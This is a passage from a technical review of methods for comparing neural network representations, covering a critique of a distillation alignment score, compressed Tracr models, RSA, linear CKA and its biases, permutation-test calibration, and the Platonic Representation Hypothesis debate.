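| Loss in logits, BERT | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Loss in logits, DistilBERT | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Haskins and Adams interpret the first pair as performing the same function, with the student relying on it more. The results are consistent with a shared function, but ablating an MLP can also damage a model in ways that have little to do with the task. In Llama and Minitron, ablating the MLP in layer 0 or layer 1 destroyed performance, probably because later layers depend on its output for almost any task. Repeating the BERT ablations on an unrelated task would show whether these two MLPs have a specific role in number sequences.

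The claim of greater reliance depends on using percentages. BERT lost 0.98 logits and DistilBERT 0.49, which was all it had. (They report exactly −100.00% for one of DistilBERT's attention heads too, so the calculation may cap losses at 100%, and the true loss could be larger.)

For the second pair, they conclude that the models use different underlying algorithms. The high cosine would then be misleading, and there are good reasons to expect it whatever the algorithms are. DistilBERT's last layer began as a copy of BERT's last layer. Training also rewarded similar hidden states at the end of the network. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) defines this reward on the final hidden states, and *LEAF* (2025) notes that the released code seems to apply it only there. The reward applies to the whole residual stream, but the last MLP makes the final addition to it. BERT's layer 6 was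 not copied into DistilBERT, so the lower cosine of 0.842 may be more informative.

Backup components are unlikely to explain the difference in reliance, because a component that compensates for another's missing output has to come after it, and only the output stage follows the last MLP. DistilBERT's last MLP could be redundant if earlier layers have already produced whatever preference the model has for the correct number. It may also add a much shorter vector than BERT's, relative to the residual stream, which would not lower the cosine similarity.

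The most important reason may be that cosine and ablation measure different parts of the activation. The PCA plots for these layers show activations averaged over prompts, and the cosine was probably computed from averages too. Averaging removes most of what distinguishes a prompt that continues with 5 from one that continues with 9. Ablation replaces the activation with an average, so it measures roughly the opposite, the effect of losing what is specific to the prompt. The average activations of two layers can therefore have a cosine near 1 even if the layers differ in the part that determines the answer.

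It is also unclear whether DistilBERT has an algorithm for this task. Its logit difference of 0.49 on 100 prompts means odds of only 1.6 to 1 in favour of the correct number. On a larger set of 384 prompts the average difference was −0.17, so the wrong number had a slightly higher logit on average. The result shows that two layers can have very similar activations while one model relies on its layer far more than the other. Showing that the algorithms differ would also require identifying the steps DistilBERT takes instead, preferably on a task it can do.

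### An alignment score for whole models

Comparing components by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams also propose a single score, computed in three steps, for how closely a student's computation matches its teacher's.

First, they ablate every component c and divide the loss in logit difference by the largest loss in that model. This gives an influence I(c) between 0 and 1, with any improvement counted as 0. Second, they pair each teacher component with the most similar student component of the same type, so several teacher components can share a partner. The similarity S is the flattened cosine for heads and the three-direction score for MLPs. Third, they compute

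A = average of S(c, c′) × (1 − |I(c) − I(c′)|)

over all pairs of a teacher component c and its partner c′. The score is 1 if every pair has identical directions and equal influence.

| Models | Task | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Minitron | Numbers | 4.18 | 4.87 | 0.978 |
| GPT2 and DistilGPT2 | Numbers | 6.12 | 3.92 | 0.945 |
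| GPT2 and DistilGPT2 | Numbers written as words | 3.85 | −1.68 | 0.940 |
| GPT2 and DistilGPT2 | Names | 3.16 | −0.54 | 0.918 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Numbers | 0.71 | −0.17 | 0.887 |
| GPT2 and DistilBERT (not teacher and student) | Numbers | 6.12 | −0.17 | 0.765 |

Haskins and Adams describe the score as weighted by influence, but every pair counts equally in the average. GPT2 and BERT each have 156 components, so a disagreement about one of them can lower the score by at most 1/156, or about 0.006. This limit applies even to the disagreement about BERT's last MLP, which they take as evidence of a different algorithm. For example, if all pairs have a similarity of 0.95, the six most important teacher components have partners with no influence, and the other 150 pairs agree perfectly on influence, the score falls only from 0.95 to 0.91.

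Because most components have little influence on any one task, the score is mainly an average of similarities. This may be why DistilGPT2 scores almost the same on digits, where it succeeds, as on number words, where it ranks the wrong answer higher. The paper takes such cases as evidence that performance is a poor guide to internal similarity. They could equally show that the score is not very sensitive to the computation a task requires.

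The comparison of GPT2 and DistilBERT is meant to show that mismatched models score low, but its score of 0.765 is surprisingly high. The influence factor never exceeds 1, so the average similarity between matched components must be at least 0.765. The two models come from separate training runs and should not share coordinates, so most cosines between their heads should be near 0. Whatever the cause, a score of 0.945 is much less impressive against a baseline of 0.765 than against a baseline of 0.

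To validate the score, Haskins and Adams added random noise to DistilGPT2's activations, with a standard deviation rising from 0 to 2. The score fell steeply at first and levelled off at about 0.2. The score therefore responds to damage, but noise strong enough to swamp the activations would lower any cosine. A more informative test would use students that have similar activations but a different known algorithm.

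They also varied how they normalised influence and matched components, which gave nine versions of the score. All nine ranked the Llama pair first, the GPT2 pair second and the BERT pair third. The values were less stable, and the GPT2 pair's score ranged from 0.812 to 0.948. The original version gave 0.865 in this check, which used 100 prompts, but 0.945 in the main results, which used 384. The paper does not discuss this gap, which is more than 60 times the width of the 95% confidence interval for the main result (0.9445 to 0.9457). The ranking of the three pairs seems fairly robust, but scores from different setups should not be compared.

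*Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains a student based on a small Llama model to match particular heads in a larger one. As a control, it compares each student head with the other heads in the teacher's circuit as well as with its assigned teacher head. A match is more convincing if the student head is clearly more similar to its assigned head than to the others.

### A compressed model with a known algorithm

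Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present *Tracr*, a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a working transformer. It gives each variable in the program its own dimensions in the residual stream. Haskins and Adams had to infer what both models were doing, but the algorithm of a Tracr model is known in advance, so researchers can use these models to check their methods. For example, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports a search method that recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly.

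Compiled models use many more dimensions than they need, so Lindner and colleagues tried to compress them. They trained a single matrix that projects the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and left all other weights unchanged. The training objective gave equal weight to penalties for wrong outputs and for differences between the compressed and original models' activations at each layer.

One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Its model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, which the trained compression reduced to six dimensions without hurting performance. With eight dimensions, the compression kept the variables that the program uses and discarded those for other letters. The top eight principal components, which are chosen by variance alone, did not separate the variables this way. Haskins and Adams reduce an MLP layer to three principal directions,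 which could likewise fail to isolate the variables that the model uses.

Another program sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, the model counts how many others are smaller. This count gives the number's target position, and an attention layer then moves the number there. In the list (30, 10, 20), the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so 10 goes first, 20 second and 30 third.

The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, even though training had penalised differences between them. Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how the two models encode the target position. The original stores it as a one-hot vector, which has one dimension for each possible position, with a 1 in the correct dimension and 0 in the rest. The compressed model seems to store it as a number in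 a single dimension. With four positions, the third is (0, 0, 1, 0) in the first encoding and 2 in the second, counting from 0.

Aligning the two models with a rotation would not remove this difference, because one-hot vectors for different positions are at right angles to each other, while the numerical versions all lie on one line. The evidence for the new encoding comes from inspecting the layers' average outputs. A useful further test would be to change the number in that dimension and check whether the token moves to the corresponding position.

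If the interpretation is right, both models compute a target position for each number and then use it to move the number there. Lindner and colleagues warn that the compressed model may no longer be faithful to the original program. It does store the variable differently, but it appears to follow the same steps.

A small change of this kind should give a cosine of 0.8. If two vectors each consist of five perpendicular parts of equal length, and four of the parts are identical while the fifth points in a new direction, their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. In the sorting model, the part that changed carries the same information in another form. Two vectors that share thirteen of fourteen such parts have a cosine of 0.93, about the same as the last MLPs of BERT and DistilBERT, but the part that differs could be the one that determines the next number.

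## Representational similarity analysis and CKA

Comparing two models' activations for the same input with cosine similarity requires shared coordinates. If the models lack them, a researcher has to fit a rotation first. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoid this step by checking whether inputs that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. For example, GPT2's activations for "seven" and "eight" could be close together and far from its activation for "Paris", and the same could be true in another model whatever its coordinates.

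### The steps of RSA

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed the method for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). A brain scanner records activity in voxels (small cubes of tissue), and nobody knows which voxel corresponds to which unit of a computer model, so matching is even harder than between two networks. They therefore compared tables of dissimilarities between activity patterns, rather than the patterns themselves, to relate two visual areas of the brain to a range of computational models.

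For two neural networks, the steps are:

1. Run both models on the same n inputs and record one activation vector per input.
2. Within each model, compute the similarity between the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives an n × n table, the representational similarity matrix (RSM).
3. List the entries below the diagonal of each table. There are n(n − 1)/2 of them, and the entries above the diagonal only repeat them.
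4. Correlate the two lists.

The diagonal compares each input with itself, so in a table of cosines it is 1 for every model. Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health advise always leaving it out. Keeping it can greatly inflate the correlation between two models' tables. Suppose that, in each of two unrelated models, the cosines between 20 different inputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between the full tables would be about 0.83, entirely because of the diagonals.

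Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the lengths of its vectors or the angles between them, so a table of their pairwise cosines, dot products or distances stays the same. The two models can also have different widths, such as 768 and 4,096 dimensions, because each model's table is n × n for n inputs.

### Four inputs and two models

Suppose two models process four inputs. Both represent a feature s at strength 3, where s is 1 for the first two inputs and −1 for the other two. Model A also represents a feature p, and model B a feature q, each at strength 1.

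| Input | s | p | q | Model A (3s, p) | Model B (3s, q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

No direction in model A's activations carries q, and none in model B's carries p. (A later layer could still work out q in model A by multiplying s and p.)

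In both models, the cosine is 0.8 between inputs 1 and 2 and between inputs 3 and 4. The models differ on the other four pairs. For inputs 1 and 3, and for inputs 2 and 4, the cosine is −0.8 in model A and −1 in model B. For inputs 1 and 4, and for inputs 2 and 3, it is −1 in model A and −0.8 in model B. How much these differences matter depends on the method of analysis.

| Entries in the tables | How the tables are compared | Score |
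|---|---|---|
| Cosines | Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 0.98 |
| Cosines | Rank (Spearman) correlation | 0.50 |
| Euclidean distances | Ordinary correlation | 0.99 |
| Cosines, after adding 10 to the first dimension of both models | Ordinary correlation | 0.14 |

Kriegeskorte and his co-authors used rank correlation for the last step, according to Klabunde and colleagues. Rank correlation uses only the order of the entries, so the small difference between −0.8 and −1 counts as much as the large one between −0.8 and 0.8.

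The last row shows how anisotropy can affect the score. After the addition, model A's vectors are (13, 1), (13, −1), (7, 1) and (7, −1). They all point in nearly the same direction, and s now mainly changes their length, which cosine ignores. The small angles that remain come mostly from p in one model and q in the other. Subtracting each model's mean restores the score of 0.98. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change Euclidean distances, so they don't need centring.

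Another way to fill the tables is to use the correlation between two activation vectors, as Kriegeskorte et al. did. Correlation first subtracts each vector's average over its own dimensions. That average depends on the choice of axes, so rotation can change the results of this version of RSA, unlike the others.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adapted CKA from earlier work on kernel methods to compare networks. Let X and Y be the two models' activation matrices, with one row per input, after subtracting the mean of each column. Linear CKA is

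CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying all of one model's activations by the same number doesn't change it.

The formula compares dimensions, but it is equivalent to comparing two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each table contains the dot product between one model's centred activations for every pair of inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables after each is flattened into a vector. This makes it close to a version of RSA, except that it keeps the diagonal, which contributes to an upward bias when there are few inputs and many dimensions. With 10,000 tokens and two models of width 768, using YᵀX saves memory because it has about 590,000 entries, while each table has 100 million.

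In the four-input example, the columns already have a mean of zero. The features s, p and q are at right angles to one another and each has a squared length of 4. XᵀX and YᵀY therefore both have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the only entry of YᵀX that isn't zero is 36, for the shared feature. This gives

CKA = 36² / (36² + 4²) = 1296/1312 = 81/82 ≈ 0.99

although half of each model's dimensions have no counterpart in the other.

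The score is so high because CKA compares every principal component of one model with every component of the other and weights each pair by the product of their variances, as Kornblith and colleagues show. The shared feature has nine times the variance of p or q, so it counts 81 times as much. If its strength were r instead of 3, CKA would be r⁴/(r⁴ + 1), which is 0.5 for r = 1 and 0.94 for r = 2.

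*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares CKA with measures based on Procrustes alignment. The Procrustes measures sum the singular values of YᵀX, whereas CKA sums their squares, which gives large components more influence. For the four inputs, the cosine between the flattened matrices after the best rotation is 0.90.

Real networks can also be similar mainly in their largest components. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten-class image classifiers trained from different random weights and found that they shared only about ten directions in a 64-unit layer near the output. A high CKA in such a layer may reflect only agreement on the classes.

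CKA became popular largely because of a simple test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional image classifiers with the same ten-layer design and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for any version of CCA. On transformers, however, every measure did reasonably well and linear CKA was not the best, so the test is a weaker reason to prefer it for language models.

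CKA also has several versions, and *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that they give different results on the same data. Some papers report the angle whose cosine is CKA, which would turn 81/82 into 9 degrees. Others replace the dot product used in linear CKA with a radial basis function (RBF), which falls towards zero as two activations move apart. If it falls quickly, only close neighbours affect the score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that a version with a quickly falling RBF still varied more between samples of 30,000 images than linear CKA did between samples of 10,000.

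### What the tables show and what they omit

RSA and CKA can detect similarity that direct cosine comparison misses. If a copy of a model has its activations rotated by 90 degrees, its cosine similarity with the original is 0 on every token, but the CKA between them is 1.

The tables can also show which inputs produce similar activations in each model. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to navigate a maze. The networks had the same architecture up to the output. One learned with DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action, and the other with PPO, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. Both solved the maze. The researchers centred the activations and computed the cosine between every pair of positions in the maze. In the DQN network, positions that were equivalent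 by the maze's symmetry had similar activations, while positions that shared only the same best action did not. The reverse was true in the PPO network.

Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also equivalent by symmetry, so overlap between the two groups can't explain the PPO result. Halvagal and colleagues also trained a network that estimates rewards, like DQN, but collects its data the way PPO does, and it showed the DQN pattern. This is good evidence that the training objective causes the difference, perhaps because the networks must produce different outputs. Direct cosine similarity could not have revealed this difference, because the two networks had no shared coordinates.

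However, the tables don't show which features the later layers use. If model A in the four-input example answers "yes" when p is positive, and model B answers "yes" when q is positive, they disagree on inputs 3 and 4, half of the inputs. If both models used only s, they would always agree. CKA is 81/82 in both cases.

The tables also don't contain the directions themselves. Even if CKA is 1, a researcher who has found a direction for harmful prompts in one model still has to fit an alignment, such as Procrustes, to find it in the other.

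Comparing tables also doesn't solve the problem of two models storing the same variable in different forms, as the original and compressed Tracr sorting models seemed to do with target positions. For four positions, CKA between the one-hot and the single-number encoding is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both carry the same information. RSA gives no score, because the one-hot vectors are all equally far apart and correlation is undefined for a list of identical entries.

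### Outliers and harmless shifts

A single unusual input can determine CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a centred set of activations, left a fraction ρ of them in place and shifted the rest by a distance c in one direction. They proved that, as c grows, the linear CKA between the original set and the shifted one approaches

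ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/L × √D

Here m is the mean of the activations that stayed in place, L is the mean squared length of all the original activations, and D is an estimate of how many directions they effectively use. After centring, shifting all activations except one is the same as shifting that one in the opposite direction, so ρ is 1/n for a single outlier among n inputs.

Suppose a model has 1,000 activations of equal length, with their variance spread evenly over 100 directions. An exact copy has a CKA of 1 with the original. If one activation in the copy moves by ten times the typical length, CKA falls to about 0.7. If it moves by a hundred times, CKA falls to about 0.02, close to the limit of 0.01 that it approaches as the distance grows, although the other 999 activations are still identical.

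Outliers this large are realistic in transformers, since the first token's vector can be enormous. If both models have such an outlier on the same input, the contrast between that input and all the others dominates both tables, and CKA is instead close to 1 however differently the models represent the other inputs. Davari and colleagues describe a real case in which a few dominant inputs were responsible for large blocks of high CKA among the later layers of big networks.

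A shift in activations that lowers CKA may not change the network's behaviour. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the shift, that layer's output stays the same. Davari and colleagues also show that moving one class of inputs away from another can leave them separable by the same linear classifier with the same margin. They designed an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA while barely changing what the network does.

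A very large shift in a transformer's residual stream is probably more harmful than this suggests, because the rescaling step would shrink the vector's values in every other direction.

CKA can also miss changes that matter. Removing low-variance components can leave CKA high even when probes on the activations lose much of their accuracy, as Ding and co-workers showed in 2021 (noted by Davari and colleagues).

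One alternative is to compare only each input's nearest neighbours in the two models. An outlier then affects its own list of neighbours and perhaps a few others, but not the whole score. However, this measures a different kind of similarity from CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can change when all the distances in a model are stretched without changing their order, for example by squaring them. Every input keeps the same neighbours, so two models can have identical neighbours and still have a low CKA.

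### Layers at similar depths in different language models

Because these measures work across architectures, researchers have used them to compare every layer of one language model with every layer of another. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared versions of ELMo, BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet this way. Linear CKA between different architectures was fairly high, even though few individual neurons had a close match in another model. Layers at the same relative depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT tended to be the most similar. Untrained GPT-2 and XLNet models were more similar within a family than across families, so some of the similarity must come from the architecture rather than training.

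Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, applied CKA to the Pythia models. The layers of the 6.9-billion-weight model fell into three blocks (the first three layers, the last layer, and everything between), with high CKA within each block. The middle layers of the 2.8-billion-weight model had low CKA with those of every other Pythia model of at least a billion weights. The 2.8-billion-weight model's architecture also departs from the family's usual pattern, but the family's benchmark results had shown no sign of a break. CKA can evidently pick out an unusual model, although the three blocks could come from a few extreme activations.

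The largest comparison of this kind uses nearest neighbours instead of CKA. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, studied 24 models with 1 to 70 billion weights from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. They ran each model on 2,048 texts from the web and recorded the last token's activation after every layer. At each layer, they found each text's ten nearest neighbours, the other texts whose activations had the highest cosine similarity with its own. The score for two layers is the average share of neighbours they have in common, which would be about 0.005 if the neighbours were chosen at random.

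Wolfram and Schein arranged the scores for each pair of models in a grid, with one model's layers as rows and the other's as columns. The highest scores lay along the diagonal, so a layer 30% of the way through one model tended to match a layer about 30% of the way through the other. To test this, they cut each grid into 5 × 5 blocks and shuffled the blocks, which preserves the similarity of adjacent layers but destroys the diagonal. The diagonal was significant for every pair, with p-values of at most 0.005. Fifteen of the 24 models belong to the Llama 3 or Gemma families, so the pairs are far from independent. However, the result also holds for pairs that include a Mamba model, which is not a transformer.

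This supports matching layers by relative depth only as a rough guide, when no better information is available. Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B. The early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one.

Shared neighbours may be weak evidence that two models process a text in similar ways. For an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, many of which ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Two models could easily both detect that kind of ending without having much else in common. Layer 30 of Llama had a completely different set of neighbours and shared six of them with layer 40 of Gemma. Wolfram and Schein found no similarly obvious feature in that set.

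They also tried random strings of characters. Early and late layers of different models still shared neighbours, mostly strings ending in the same few characters, but the diagonal disappeared. The diagonal is therefore more convincing than a high score alone, since a superficial feature that every layer picks up would not produce a diagonal.

The choice of texts also matters when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with the version Google trained to follow instructions. Corresponding layers were similar at every depth on web text, but on prompts that contained instructions, similarity was much lower in the later layers. Testing only web text would have missed most of what the training changed.

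## Baselines, significance and benchmarks for similarity scores

Two unrelated models can score close to 0 on one similarity measure and above 0.4 on another. Wolfram and Schein's measure of shared neighbours had a chance level of about 0.005, whereas the chance level of ordinary CKA depends on the models' width and the number of inputs. A researcher who reports a CKA of 0.6 therefore needs to know what the same activations would score if the models had nothing in common.

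### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates this null baseline by breaking the link between the two models' inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a version that works with any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score with the correct pairing, so that row i of both activation matrices belongs to the same input.
2. Put the rows of the second matrix in a random order. This pairs the first model's activation for one input with the second model's activation for another.
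3. Recompute the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, with a new random order each time. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 repetitions.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the original. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by K + 1.

If none of 200 shuffled scores reaches the original score, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Shuffling doesn't change either model's activations, so the shuffled scores include any effects of width, outliers and anisotropy.

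The p-value doesn't show how similar the models are, so Gröger and colleagues also rescale the score. They take τ, the 95th percentile of the original and shuffled scores together, and compute

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative results counted as 0. An original score of 0.60 with a τ of 0.44 gives a calibrated score of 0.29.

Shuffling individual tokens can make the p-value too small, because the test treats tokens as independent even though activations within a prompt are related. It is safer to use one activation per prompt, or to shuffle prompts of equal length as whole blocks.

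Even a correct significance test rules out only the possibility that the two models respond to the inputs in unrelated ways. Two models would pass if the activations of both varied with prompt length.

### Why wide layers score higher

Suppose two models of width d process n inputs, and every entry of every activation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA compares two n × n tables of dot products, one for each model. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an activation with itself, which is about d. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated activations, so it averages 0, and its square averages d.

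CKA multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. The n diagonal entries contribute about nd². The other products are negative as often as positive, so they nearly cancel. CKA then divides by the sizes of the two tables. The squared entries of each table add up to nd² on the diagonal and about n²d elsewhere, which gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

For 768 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the chance level is 0.768/1.768, or about 0.43. Two unrelated models of width 4,096 would score 0.80 on the same number of inputs. At width 768, lowering the chance level to 0.01 would take about 76,000 inputs.

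The bias also raises the scores of models that have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, even if the shared signal is weak. In their setup, two models of width 768 score about 0.58 with 1,000 inputs but would score 0.25 with unlimited inputs.

Real activations rarely vary equally in all directions, which lowers the chance level. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average of ordinary linear CKA over all shuffles as

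√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

where P_A and P_B are the models' participation ratios. A participation ratio is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the principal components, and it estimates how many directions a model effectively uses. If both ratios are 50, the chance level for 1,000 inputs is 0.05, whatever the width.

In the random example, the bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Debiased CKA sets them to zero and adjusts the centring to match. Over shuffles of n inputs, its mean is 0 and its variance is 2/(n(n − 3)), so with 1,000 inputs its standard deviation is about 0.0014. The two random models that score 0.43 on ordinary CKA would usually score within 0.003 of zero on debiased CKA.

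Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, confirmed this with random matrices of 1,024 rows. One matrix had 1,024 columns, and they varied the other from 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

They then compared two image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same images. Shuffling the brain responses lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and not at all for MEG, which records magnetic fields. With the correct pairing, debiased CKA was slightly positive for fMRI and zero for MEG. The ordinary MEG scores were therefore no evidence that the classifiers and the brains responded to the images in similar ways.

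Brain recordings capture only some of the neurons, which is a further problem. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) introduces a version of CKA that also corrects for this. The correction matters less for artificial networks, where a researcher can record every dimension.

### The best score over all layers

Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If a paper reports only the highest score, deeper models have more chances to get a high one. Gröger and colleagues simulated models with independent random activations at every layer, and the maximum CKA score was higher for 128-layer models than for 2-layer models.

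To correct for this, they shuffle the inputs in the same way at every layer, record the best score after each shuffle, and compare the original best score with the shuffled ones. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the best result doesn't remove the inflation.

With many inputs, searching for the highest similarity score inflates that score only slightly. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which for debiased CKA is less than 0.005 with 1,000 inputs and about 0.09 with 50. A more serious problem for ordinary CKA is that its chance level depends on how many directions a layer effectively uses, so the search favours layers with a high chance level.

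### Do large models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and three co-authors proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They expected this even of networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. As part of their evidence, they compared vision models' representations of images with language models' representations of the captions. A caption's nearest neighbours in a language model matched the image's nearest neighbours in a vision model more closely when the language model was more capable.

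Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with calibrated scores. Using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, they compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 model pairs. They took each pair's best score over all layers and correlated these scores with the language models' capability ranking. The Procrustes figures cover only 48 of the pairs.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Calibrated scores |
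|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a radial basis function | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours among the nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours among the nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and shared neighbours, but the growth of global similarity with capability largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the arrangement of all the inputs. They also found no increase in agreement about how far apart the neighbours are.

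For linear CKA, the trend weakened but was still moderate, with a correlation of 0.45. The result for debiased CKA is puzzling because its chance level is already zero, so calibration should hardly change it. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in each of the four families of language models it tested.

The same paper offers an explanation for the weaker trend in ordinary CKA. The calibration threshold for the best score depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. If the chance level grows faster with model size than the best score does, calibration can erase or reverse a trend. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family and from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When the comparison used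 only middle layers or only last layers, calibration didn't change the sign of the trend in any family.

*From Plato to Aristotle* concludes that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, because the trends come from few models (only three sizes of LLaMA-1) and are sensitive to preprocessing. Huh and his co-authors clipped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the trend for BLOOMZ's middle layers changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours.

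*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that shared neighbours and CKA differ in two ways at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. The share of links that two models had in common grew with capability even after calibration, but the trend flattened when the lengths also had to agree. The paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the one for shared neighbours.

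The neighbour result may itself reflect only broad categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision model, DINOv2, with a language model of three billion weights. The two shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs but only 0.8% among 15 million. In the larger set, an input's ten nearest neighbours resemble it much more closely, so the models must make much finer distinctions to agree on them. Agreement remained stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the inputs.

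Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same kind. In the larger sets, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still shared 35% to 62% of their nearest neighbours, so a score that would be high for a vision model and a language model could be low for two language models.

### Reference points for cosine and PCA comparisons

A permutation test doesn't show whether two models are more alike than an arbitrary pair of models of the same kind. A direct comparison by cosine similarity or PCA needs further reference points to show this.

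One baseline is the similarity between two models trained from different random seeds. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), treat a difference between two representations as detectable only if it is larger than the difference between two seeds. Direct cosines require shared coordinates, so the baseline for a distilled student is another student trained from the same initial weights, with the data in a different order. If the two students have a cosine of 0.95 with each other and 0.94 with the teacher, they differ from the teacher hardly more than they differ from each other.

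Comparing deliberately mismatched components shows how specific a match is. The last MLP layers of BERT and DistilBERT had a cosine similarity of 0.928. This would be evidence of a specific match if BERT's other MLP layers scored about 0.3 with the same DistilBERT layer, but not if they scored 0.9.

An untrained model with the same architecture shows how much similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. Gröger and colleagues fed identical random inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Real text could give a higher score, because a wide random network can roughly preserve the distances between its inputs, and two networks that do this would have similar distances between their activations. The student just before distillation is a better baseline for a student that started with its teacher's layers. DistilBERT's last MLP began as a copy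 of BERT's, so the two may have been more similar before distillation than after.

Splitting the prompts into two random halves shows how noisy the mean activations are. If one model's means from the two halves have a cosine of only 0.9, a cosine of 0.85 between models is close to the highest that can be expected. For PCA, a researcher can fit the components on each half and compute the principal angles between the two sets of directions. A direction that changes substantially between halves is too unstable to compare between models. The means should be centred first, because a large constant part, such as the first token's vector, could otherwise make the halves agree almost perfectly.

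### Testing the measures themselves

Ding and colleagues also tested whether linear CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA respond to changes that affect what a network can do but not to other changes. PWCCA is a version of CCA that weights directions by how much of the activations they account for.

One test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until each measure showed a larger change than a new training seed would cause. CKA passed that threshold only after 97% of the components were gone, when the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes passed it at about 85%, with probe accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with probe accuracy at 75%.

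PWCCA did badly on a different test, where it scored layer 7 of BERT as less similar to layer 7 of a BERT trained from another seed than to any other layer of the first network. CKA could distinguish a change of seed from a change of three layers.

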